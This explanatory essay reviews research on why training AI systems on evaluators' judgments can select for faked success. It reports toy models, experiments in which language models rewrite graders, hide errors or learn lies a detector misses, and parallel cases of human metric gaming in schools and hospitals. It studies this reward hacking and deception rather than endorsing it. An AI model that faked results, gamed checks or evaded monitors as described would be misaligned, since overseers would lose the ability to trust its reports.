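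The formal model leaves out false beliefs that come from the AI's own reports, because the evaluator's observations in it depend only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's money and falsely tells them the money is growing. The formal model may understate the problem for language models, since much of what they produce is reports on how things went.

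Finally, the theorem is about the best-scoring policy after unlimited comparisons, and real training may never reach it.

### Correcting for the blind spot

These examples go wrong partly because the learner treats the user's judgments as accurate. If it were given what the user believes on seeing each log, it could correct for those beliefs. Suppose the user judges a silent log to be worth 4.5 points more than stopping, and is 90% sure that the silence means a quiet success. A learner given both numbers can calculate that a quiet success is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points, and reward quiet successes instead of silent logs.

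This works for NumPy because the learner can infer the value of stopping from other logs that the user can't misread. It fails for CUDA because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent asked for errors to be discarded, so the learner can infer only an average of the two successes' values from the user's feedback. Both have a true value of 11, but if the user thinks they are equally likely, values of 111 with errors discarded and −89 without would produce the same feedback. A learner that adopted those values would train the agent to discard errors every time.

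Lang and colleagues characterize this leftover uncertainty in general. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns returns into apparent returns by averaging over the user's beliefs, and let $\Gamma$ be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for runs. Two return functions produce the same feedback exactly when they differ by a constant plus an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

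The user's feedback cannot distinguish between returns that differ by a change that averages out to zero under every belief the user might form ($\ker \mathbf{B}$) and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce ($\operatorname{im} \Gamma$). If zero is the only such change, the feedback and perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs are enough to recover what they want. Otherwise, no amount of this kind of feedback can determine what they want.

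They tested the correction on four versions of the two examples, with $r = 1$ throughout:

| Situation | Standard training | Training that models the user's belief | Really best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Normal log | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stops | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
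| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Standard training got all four wrong, and the corrected version got three right. However, the theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The correction worked reliably only where the theory guaranteed it would. In ambiguous cases it can even make things worse. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard training does.

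The correction also requires exact knowledge of the user's beliefs, which nobody has. If there is no ambiguity to begin with, a small mistake about those beliefs causes only a small mistake about the returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly bounds the error in a learned reward when the learner's beliefs about the hidden state are inexact. Neither result helps if the beliefs are badly wrong.

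A more basic difficulty is that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), replaces complete histories with features, such as whether a program works. The evaluator estimates how strongly each feature is present and adds up their values. This model also covers a person who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard for them to check.

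Suppose a user cares whether a program works and whether it is secure, and always assumes that working programs are secure. Their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two features. If they instead sometimes recognize that a working program is insecure, the learner can separate the values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs that observations produce vary enough to span all the feature combinations that can occur.

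Developers don't have a list of the features people care about, either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute will do if its features can be translated linearly into the person's own, in a way that fits the person's beliefs, and if its own beliefs are varied enough. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they don't test this experimentally. Meeting one requirement also makes the other harder to meet, because a longer list of features is more likely to include what the person cares about but requires more varied observations to determine.

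### Neglect, interference and penalties

An earlier theorem, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), is bleaker but concerns neglect more than deception. It assumes that a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can always gain a little more by taking resources from the attributes its goal omits. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

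One example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Each attribute gets a score of zero or more, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5 points, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two drop to zero, and the total falls to about 14.1.

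Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove under what conditions the loss has no limit. Roughly, it must be impossible for any attribute to grow or shrink forever while overall welfare stays acceptable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. But the revenue in their example is real. The system has taken resources from the other goals without faking anything, and everyone may know it. In one remedy they analyze, the person keeps revising the goal in light of how resources are currently allocated, which requires that the person can see the allocation.

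An AI can also withhold information from somebody without working against them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps, although it may have to find out what those goals are. The paper counts an action as interference if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

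Even this assistant sometimes has to interfere. It may know something that it can convey only through what it hides. For example, it might blank out the description of a product it knows to be defective, and a customer who knows this habit would take the blank as a warning. It may also withhold information to learn a person's preferences from how they choose without it, or to help someone who makes more mistakes when they have more to consider. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still have well-calibrated beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They also prove that when both sides play optimally, there is always an equally good solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. A missing log entry is therefore weak evidence of deception until someone knows why it is missing and how the user interpreted its absence.

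*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text can't tell an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly, whatever the model's size or training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator never errs during training, training can't separate an AI that reports the truth from one that reports what the evaluator believes. Both papers describe cases where the two systems score the same, so training has no way to favor the honest one, but neither shows that the other scores higher.

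Li and colleagues give conditions under which deception no longer benefits the agent. They add a monitor that reads everything the agent did and reports any deception, and a verifier that checks each report. The agent's payoff is its observed score minus a penalty for verified deception. In every equilibrium, the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive, provided that an honest policy is among those with the best actual performance, the verifier is perfect, and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation error. In the CUDA example at even odds and 50% suspicion, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from evaluation error and the installation fails half the time, so a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure is enough.

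The result still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes. If a correct report earns the monitor at least $c$ points more than an incorrect one, the verifier's average score for any report can be off by less than $c/2$ without making a false report score higher than a true one. The penalties must still outweigh the gains after allowing for those mistakes. But the limit on the verifier's error must hold for everything the agent could possibly do, including any behavior that training finds because the verifier misjudges it. The theorem also assumes that the monitor sees the whole record, which rules out the blind spot.

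## Why would faking be the default rather than the exception?

Since training may never reach the best-scoring policy, it matters what people mean when they call deception the "default" result of training on appearances. They could mean any of three things:

- The highest-scoring policy is deceptive.
- Training usually arrives at a deceptive policy.
- Deception appears unless developers take specific steps to prevent it.

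Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, stealing the answers may be the surest way to pass an exam, even though most students never consider it and a locked cabinet stops most of those who do. The theorem of Lang and colleagues is about the highest score. Only training runs can show where training tends to end up, and the claim about specific steps depends on what developers do anyway.

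### When a fake outscores honest work

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates when the highest-scoring policy is deceptive. An AI that works honestly on a task succeeds with probability $p$, scoring 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The AI can also fake a success. The evaluator catches the fake with probability $d$, in which case the AI scores $-k$. Otherwise, the fake scores 1.

A fake therefore averages $(1-d) - dk$, or $1 - d(1+k)$. With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 1$, three policies compare as follows:

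| Policy | Average score | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 30% | $d$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | $p$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always fake | $1 - d(1+k)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Work honestly, fake the failures | $p + (1-p)\,[1 - d(1+k)]$ | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Always faking beats honest work when

$$d < \frac{1-p}{1+k}$$

At $p = 0.6$, the limit is 20% if the penalty for a caught fake is 1 point, and 4% if it is 9 points. An evaluator who catches 5% of fakes could therefore deter this policy with a heavy enough penalty.

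An AI that works honestly and fakes only its failures is harder to deter than one that always fakes. An honest failure scores 0, so faking it raises the expected score whenever the chance of being caught, $d$, is below $1/(1+k)$, which is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 10% for a 9-point one. This limit doesn't depend on the success rate, as was also true for the agent that hid its CUDA errors. If effort doesn't lower the score, faking only failures never scores less than always faking, because the AI doesn't risk a penalty on tasks it completes honestly.

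The success rate affects how much the AI can gain by faking. If the evaluator catches 20% of fakes and deducts 1 point for each one it catches, faking the failures adds 0.03 points per task when honest work succeeds 95% of the time, and 0.54 when it succeeds 10% of the time. Deception should therefore be more common on hard tasks. Fakes may also be hardest to spot on those tasks, which would strengthen the effect. But the AI has to know that it has failed. If it can't tell a wrong proof from a right one, it will submit both in the same way.

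Experiments with AI agents mostly fit this prediction, although they measure reward hacking, which need not mislead anyone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat available. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which used twenty programming tasks, more models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. A falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks may therefore be misleading, because models may still cheat on harder ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models that solved more problems generally cheated less, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

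*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It found an internal signal in three language models that rises as failures accumulate, and that rose over the turns before a model cheated. Moderately reducing the signal made one model, Qwen, cheat less. In another, GPT-OSS, the signal did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that ended in honest failure, so the signal can rise without the model cheating.

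Effort changes the result. Suppose each honest attempt costs $c$ points and a fake costs nothing. Always faking then beats faking only the failures when

$$c > p\,d\,(1+k)$$

Suppose an honest success or an undetected fake earns 1 point, a caught fake loses 1 point, and the evaluator catches 10% of fakes. An AI that always succeeds honestly would still do better by faking if the effort of honest work took away more than 0.2 points. If it succeeded only 10% of the time, losing more than 0.02 points to effort would make faking immediately better than trying first and faking after a failure. Effort can therefore lead to deception on easy tasks too. In training, it matters only if it affects the score, for example through a time limit or a penalty for long answers.

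*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found less cheating on larger datasets and attributes this to honest patterns being easier to learn from more data. Agents took the shortcut more often when it remained the easiest way to get a high score. But the lowest rate of cheating, 16.3%, came on a classification task with no signal to learn. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the rate there should have been high. The kind of shortcut available may matter as much.

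### Training has to find the fake

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model has tried. Suppose a model fakes its answer to a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. If training samples 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is a fake is 1.6%. With 64 attempts, it is 6.2%.

Once a fake turns up, a popular training algorithm called GRPO reinforces it much more on a hard problem, where few honest attempts succeed. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If one fake among 16 attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the fake gets a boost of about 3.9. If 12 honest attempts also score 1, the boost is only about 0.5.

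*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this process in 325 training runs. Small language models could either solve programming problems or exploit a loophole the researchers had left open. In one setup, a model could write its own version of the test that would grade it. The researchers recorded when at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole. The timing varied between training recipes that began with the same model, and even between repeated runs of one recipe. A model that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner.

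Based on the arithmetic, more attempts per problem could make cheating take over sooner. Ordering the problems from easy to hard could do the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering puts the hard problems late in training, where correct answers are rare and compete less with cheating.

A model can also fail to learn a way of faking success that is in plain view. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that would check the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, change it into an easier one, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle.

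The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. That model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, which is the policy of faking only the failures. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the checker, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. Several models that had not cheated before learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

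When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B barely cheated throughout training and solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end. Cheating on the rest would have raised its score, but training did not lead it to that policy.

A model's starting habits can also steer it away from good behavior. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple safety tests for language models and found that capable models settled on rewarding strategies before discovering the safe one. Limited exploration therefore favors whatever the model already tends to do, honest or not, provided it earns enough reward.

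Early fakes may also be clumsy enough for people to catch, as Christiano argued about sensor tampering. With a 1-point penalty, a fake that the evaluator catches 90% of the time scores −0.8 on average, which is worse than admitting failure. But some fakes work the first time, such as a one-line edit that makes every test pass.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning increases cheating. It tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3 cheated at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. The increase is large, but cheating was still the exception. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the result suggestive and warns against inferring general trends from such comparisons.

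### Penalizing only the fakes that people catch

As in Christiano's 2021 story, penalties for detected fakes leave the undetected ones with their full reward. Suppose an AI has failed 100 times. It admits 50 of the failures, hides 40 clumsily and hides 10 well. The evaluator catches 90% of the clumsy fakes and 10% of the good ones, or 37 in total. If an undetected fake earns 1 point and a detected one loses 1 point, a clumsy fake averages −0.8, an admission 0 and a good fake 0.8. Training therefore favors good fakes over both alternatives. If the AI eventually turns all 100 failures into good fakes, the number detected falls from 37 to 10 even though the total number of fakes has doubled.

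In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) write, "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior". They argue that supervisors will struggle to tell whether a later policy behaves better or has only learned which misbehavior goes unnoticed.

The argument assumes that the AI sometimes produces good fakes, and that a penalty for one kind of fake doesn't discourage the others. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens in practice. Their lie detector was a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. They simulated raters who gave the truth 1 point, a lie the detector missed 2 points, and a lie it caught −1. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI about rumored problems with an app, and the AI can disclose a fault or deny it.

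When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, in which the model tries out its own answers, more than 85% of answers became lies once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the original data. If the models had lied without regard to the detector, a lie would have averaged $2 - 3d$ points, where $d$ is the share of lies caught, and lying would have beaten the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But the models had moved to the kinds of lies that the detector missed, so its detection rate on the original data was a poor guide to how many of their new lies it would catch.

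Better detection produced more honest models. With a detector that caught 95% of the original lies, 8% of one model's answers were lies, compared with 93% for a model trained against a detector that caught 57%. A lie that escaped the better detector would still have been worth more than the truth, but Cundy and Gleave suggest that, at detection rates of around 90%, undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn their higher value. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers instead of letting it try its own. At realistic detection rates, the resulting models lied less than 25% of the time.

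The experiment assumes that raters prefer every undetected lie to the truth, so it can't show how often real raters create that incentive. It does show that training can select for undetected deception in a language model, and that this depends heavily on how good the detector is and how freely the model explores.

### Does the AI have to want the reward?

The researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming its goal, though many descriptions of this problem make it sound as though a trained AI wants a high score. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, Turner thinks reward becomes the goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful future systems, while the writer Gwern disputes this for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

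If a robot gets a point whenever it puts trash in a bin, the point strengthens whatever led up to the action, such as recognizing a can and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't considering the points, this gives it no particular reason to start wanting them. It might later learn that pressing a button also produces points and leave the button alone, because pressing it doesn't clear any trash. Similarly, people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants. But a robot that wants points and one that wants a clean floor can earn the same score in training, so the developer can't tell from the score which one it has.

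This is a good objection to inferring an AI's goals directly from its reward. It weakens the argument about deception less, since training reinforced the robot hand's illusion whether or not earning points was the hand's goal. The objection matters more to whether an AI will search for ways to fake results. An AI that never considers faking will never earn a reward for it, and one that has learned a single trick may not look for others.

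However, language models know more than the robot did when they begin reinforcement learning. They have read about raters, software tests and AI training, so from the start they can consider what an evaluator will accept, and reward can strengthen that way of thinking. Wherever the evaluator makes mistakes, thinking this way will also score better than simply trying to do the task.

Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to become better at using such knowledge, an ability they call situational awareness. Knowing what users want and what it can do would help a model in many ordinary tasks. The same knowledge would let it behave well most of the time and exploit only the errors it predicts its supervisors won't notice.

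In the model, this means the average detection rate no longer protects the evaluator. Suppose an undetected fake gains 1 point and a caught one loses 3, and the evaluator catches 90% of fakes on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. An AI that fakes success whenever it fails averages −1 point per fake. An AI that knows which tasks have weak checks can fake only on those, and average 0.6.

Researchers often call this behavior playing the training game. An AI can do this without a secret long-term plan, because it may care only about its score on the current task. That short-term motive is easier to test for than a scheme to gain power later. Developers can give the AI a chance to cheat successfully in a safe setting and see whether it does. An AI with a longer-term aim might pass the test by waiting. The test also becomes less reliable if developers keep penalizing fraud they discover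 long afterwards, because the AI may learn to anticipate later audits.

Ngo and colleagues present their argument about future systems as conceptual. In it, an AI gets around the exploration problem by working out which fakes will succeed, so it doesn't have to stumble on one. But knowledge alone may not be enough. The models in *Countdown-Code* could read the program that graded them, and most still didn't exploit it without earlier examples. Those models were small, so the result is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

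A model's stated values don't settle whether it will cheat, either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed taking a shortcut when asked about dilemmas, yet it cheated on 86% of its attempts at impossible programming tasks. The dilemmas and the programming tasks were different, but a model can evidently express disapproval of cheating and still cheat.

### What counts as a countermeasure?

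The claim that deception appears without specific countermeasures assumes some standard way to train an AI. Ordinary training already includes choices that affect deception, even if developers make them for other reasons. For example, developers penalize a model for moving away from the starting model mainly to keep its writing from degenerating. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, which used a detector that caught about 70% of the original lies, a strong penalty also brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. They doubt that such a strong penalty would be practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models now use ever weaker ones.

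The standard practice of keeping any training example that passes a checker also makes cheating more likely. Cheats entered the training examples in *Countdown-Code* this way. Khalifa and colleagues could remove them because arithmetic answers are easy to verify. A direct penalty during training also reduced cheating to below 20%, but their detector was perfect because every cheat involved editing a file. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when some cheats go undetected.

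The order of the training problems also affects when cheating takes over. Deng and colleagues used a simulation of the training process to choose four orderings, which delayed that point by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orderings. This gives developers more time to teach a model before they have to stop, but the loophole remains if they continue.

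## Do people judged by numbers manage the numbers?

Employers and governments have long judged people by numbers that capture only part of their work. Schools report test scores, hospitals report waiting times, and police forces report how many crimes they solve. Several of these systems have gone wrong in public, and the investigations that followed give some idea of how often people who could have faked a number did so.

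### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments could tell whether their social programs worked. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now known as Campbell's law. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

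One of Campbell's examples compares voting and census figures from Chicago. Officials protected the voting process with elaborate safeguards and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes determined who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, which is the share of crimes solved. Police could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also reward a captured burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell cites, believed that many of these confessions were false. Both practices corrupt the clearance rate, and trading lighter sentences for confessions also corrupts justice.

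In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and earned more when the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test and argued that they had agreed only to raise scores on that test.

Goodhart's law comes from economics. Charles Goodhart was explaining why the British government had failed to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports his conclusion that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody relies on it to control something. The law is about a relationship between quantities, so it can hold even if every figure is accurate. For example, if people change how they use money, the money supply may stop predicting inflation without anyone having misreported it. Campbell's law, which people often treat as the same law,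 is about pressure on the people who produce the number and the damage this does to their work.

Both laws can apply even to a well-chosen measure, but employers often choose the wrong one. Kerr (1995) described this mistake in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article. A university, for example, may hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Kerr argued that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often neglecting everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that seems to conflict with what managers want may be deliberate.

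### Why a weak incentive can be the best one

An employer who hopes for B could reward B, but only if they can measure it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what an employer should do when only part of a job is measurable.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker does some work even without a bonus. If the tasks compete for the worker's energy, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

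Suppose a school can test basic skills but not curiosity or clear thinking. An extra hour of teaching basic skills is worth $v_1$ to the school, an hour of teaching the rest is worth $v_2$, and each extra hour on basic skills takes $x$ hours away from the rest. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for an hour's worth of basic skills is

$$b = v_1 - x\,v_2$$

Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth \$10 and an hour on the rest is worth \$15. If extra work on basic skills takes no time from the rest, the school should pay the full \$10 as a bonus. If each extra hour on basic skills takes 0.4 hours from the rest, the best bonus drops to \$4. If it takes two-thirds of an hour, the best bonus is zero, and beyond that any bonus does more harm than good. The best bonus is smaller still if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

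Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. If the contractor finds both kinds of work equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for punctuality will lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to divide the time however the owner prefers. So if a job done without any care is worthless, the owner should pay a fixed fee, even though punctuality is easy to measure. Another solution is to split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with a large bonus and the rest to someone with a small one.

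Nobody in these examples deceives anyone, because the students do learn more basic skills and the contractor does finish on time. But the model also covers workers who raise the measure without doing what the employer wants, for example by manipulating accounts, and this risk is another reason to keep the bonus small. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

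### True numbers and false ones

A person can raise a number by shifting effort, exploiting its definition or falsifying the record. Campbell describes Soviet nail factories that made only their largest nails when planners judged output by weight. They shifted effort to the wrong product, but they did produce the weight of nails they were credited with.

English hospitals had a target to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours. According to Bevan and Hood, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. This exploited the definition of a bed, and anyone who relied on the figures would have believed patients were getting beds sooner than they were. An ambulance service that records a nine-minute response as taking under eight minutes is instead falsifying its data.

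Shifting effort toward what is measured can do as much harm as exploiting a definition or falsifying a record, but it doesn't mislead the evaluator about what the number is supposed to measure. A major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The figure for new patients was accurate and would have misled only someone who took it as a sign of how the whole department was doing.

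### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The most careful estimate of falsification comes from Chicago's public schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had changed students' answers or told students the answers. They had every answer that students in more than 40,000 classes, from grades 3 to 7, gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

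They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since students can't retain knowledge they never had. If $r_t$ is the class's rank by gain this year, from 0 to 1, and $r_{t+1}$ is the same students' rank the next year, the measure is

$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

A class that goes from the 95th percentile to the 10th gets 1.71. One that drops only to the 50th, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, gets 1.15.

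The other sign was strange patterns of answers, such as half a class giving identical answers to several hard questions in a row, or students missing easy questions but getting difficult ones right.

In most classes, these two signs were almost unrelated. But in the classes with the strangest answers, large swings in scores were much more common than that pattern predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. When they tested it on data in which they had corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the change only 4% of the time.

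In 2002, the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous year. The randomly chosen classes were retested in either reading or math, and the other rows are for reading only.

| Classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
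| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Smaller gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Randomly chosen | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept all of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method could tell good teaching from cheating. The tests were still fairly informative about the city as a whole, though badly wrong about the classes that cheated. If one class in 20 inflated its gain by 16 points, the citywide average would be only 0.8 points too high, compared with a typical gain of about 14.

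The cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting some students who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. The overall rate, by the strictest definition, was 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. This fits the cost-and-detection model, in which people gain most from faking when honest work is likely to fail.

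Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes with students from more than one grade, where a teacher would have had to handle two sets of correct answers. It was about 50% more likely when teachers gave the test to their own students.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the English health service published a star rating for each of its organizations, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organizations did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe this as a system of "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

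Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 that had fallen to 5.3%. Official figures show that by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. A general improvement in British medicine is therefore unlikely to explain the change, although differences in how the four countries kept their records could.

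In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% in a survey two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, and hospitals overstated how short they had become.

Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times from over eight minutes to under eight. In an accurate record, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and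 others more than 50%.

The evidence about hospital waiting lists is more mixed. National auditors found that nine hospital organizations had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following incorrect procedures made some of these changes, but others looked deliberate. In spot checks of 41 organizations, auditors found errors in at least one measure at 19 but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. Treating every error as deliberate would therefore have greatly overstated the dishonesty.

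Nobody checked the reported figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. As they argued in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, when an organization meets its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well. Unmeasured care may have gotten worse, or someone may have altered the data.

### Hidden queues and unwanted accounts

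The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, had a similar problem with waiting times. Its goal was to see new patients within 14 days. In 2014, after a retired doctor from the Phoenix hospital made public allegations, the department's inspector general examined the records of 226 patients there. The hospital had reported that they waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the actual average was 115 days. The inspector general also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list.

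Waiting times were a factor in managers' bonuses and raises. In a national audit the same year, 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. Some of this may have been confusion about complicated rules. Besides leading to unfair bonuses, the false figures could hide a shortage of doctors, because a hospital with an average wait of 115 days may need more of them, while one with a wait of 24 days may only need better scheduling.

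At Wells Fargo, an American bank, branch employees had demanding targets for selling extra products to customers. Some opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and sometimes moved customers' money into them so that the accounts would count toward the targets. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay \$185 million in penalties to federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It later reviewed about 165 million accounts and identified up to 3.5 million, or about 2%, that customers might not have authorized. The review relied on how people had used the accounts, so the 3.5 million probably included some that customers had wanted.

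### How common was it, and what held it down?

These figures count different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate of cheating. The Chicago estimate is a share of classes, the Wells Fargo figure is a share of accounts, and the English figures are shares of organizations. An ambulance service where one dispatcher altered a few records counts the same as one where everybody did. Investigators also tended to look where they already suspected a problem, which raises the rates, and they missed well-hidden cheating, which lowers them.

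Still, much of the performance in Chicago and England was honest, even though some people cheated. Most retested classes that had not been suspected of cheating kept nearly all their gains, and English patients reported somewhat shorter waits. The Phoenix figures were far less informative, because the actual wait was nearly five times the reported one.

Outside checks seem to have helped. An outside evaluator exposed the contractors in Texarkana, and the teachers' union acted as a watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. Jacob and Levitt thought schools could greatly reduce the kind of cheating the two had measured, at fairly low cost, by adopting safeguards like those used for college entrance exams. But an auditor who benefits from good numbers may not check them carefully. Soviet supervisors answered for the same production figures as the factories they oversaw, so they tolerated or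 even encouraged manipulation. They had much the same reason to overlook problems as the fictional auditors in Christiano's 2021 story.

Many people also report bad news when they could hide it. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital organization that twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant program and suspended the program. Of the nine organizations that improperly adjusted their waiting lists, four identified the problem themselves. The other five cases came to light only through outside pressure, and the problem in Phoenix only through a whistleblower. Bevan and Hood worry that targets weaken this honesty, because people who report accurately learn that doing so hurts them.

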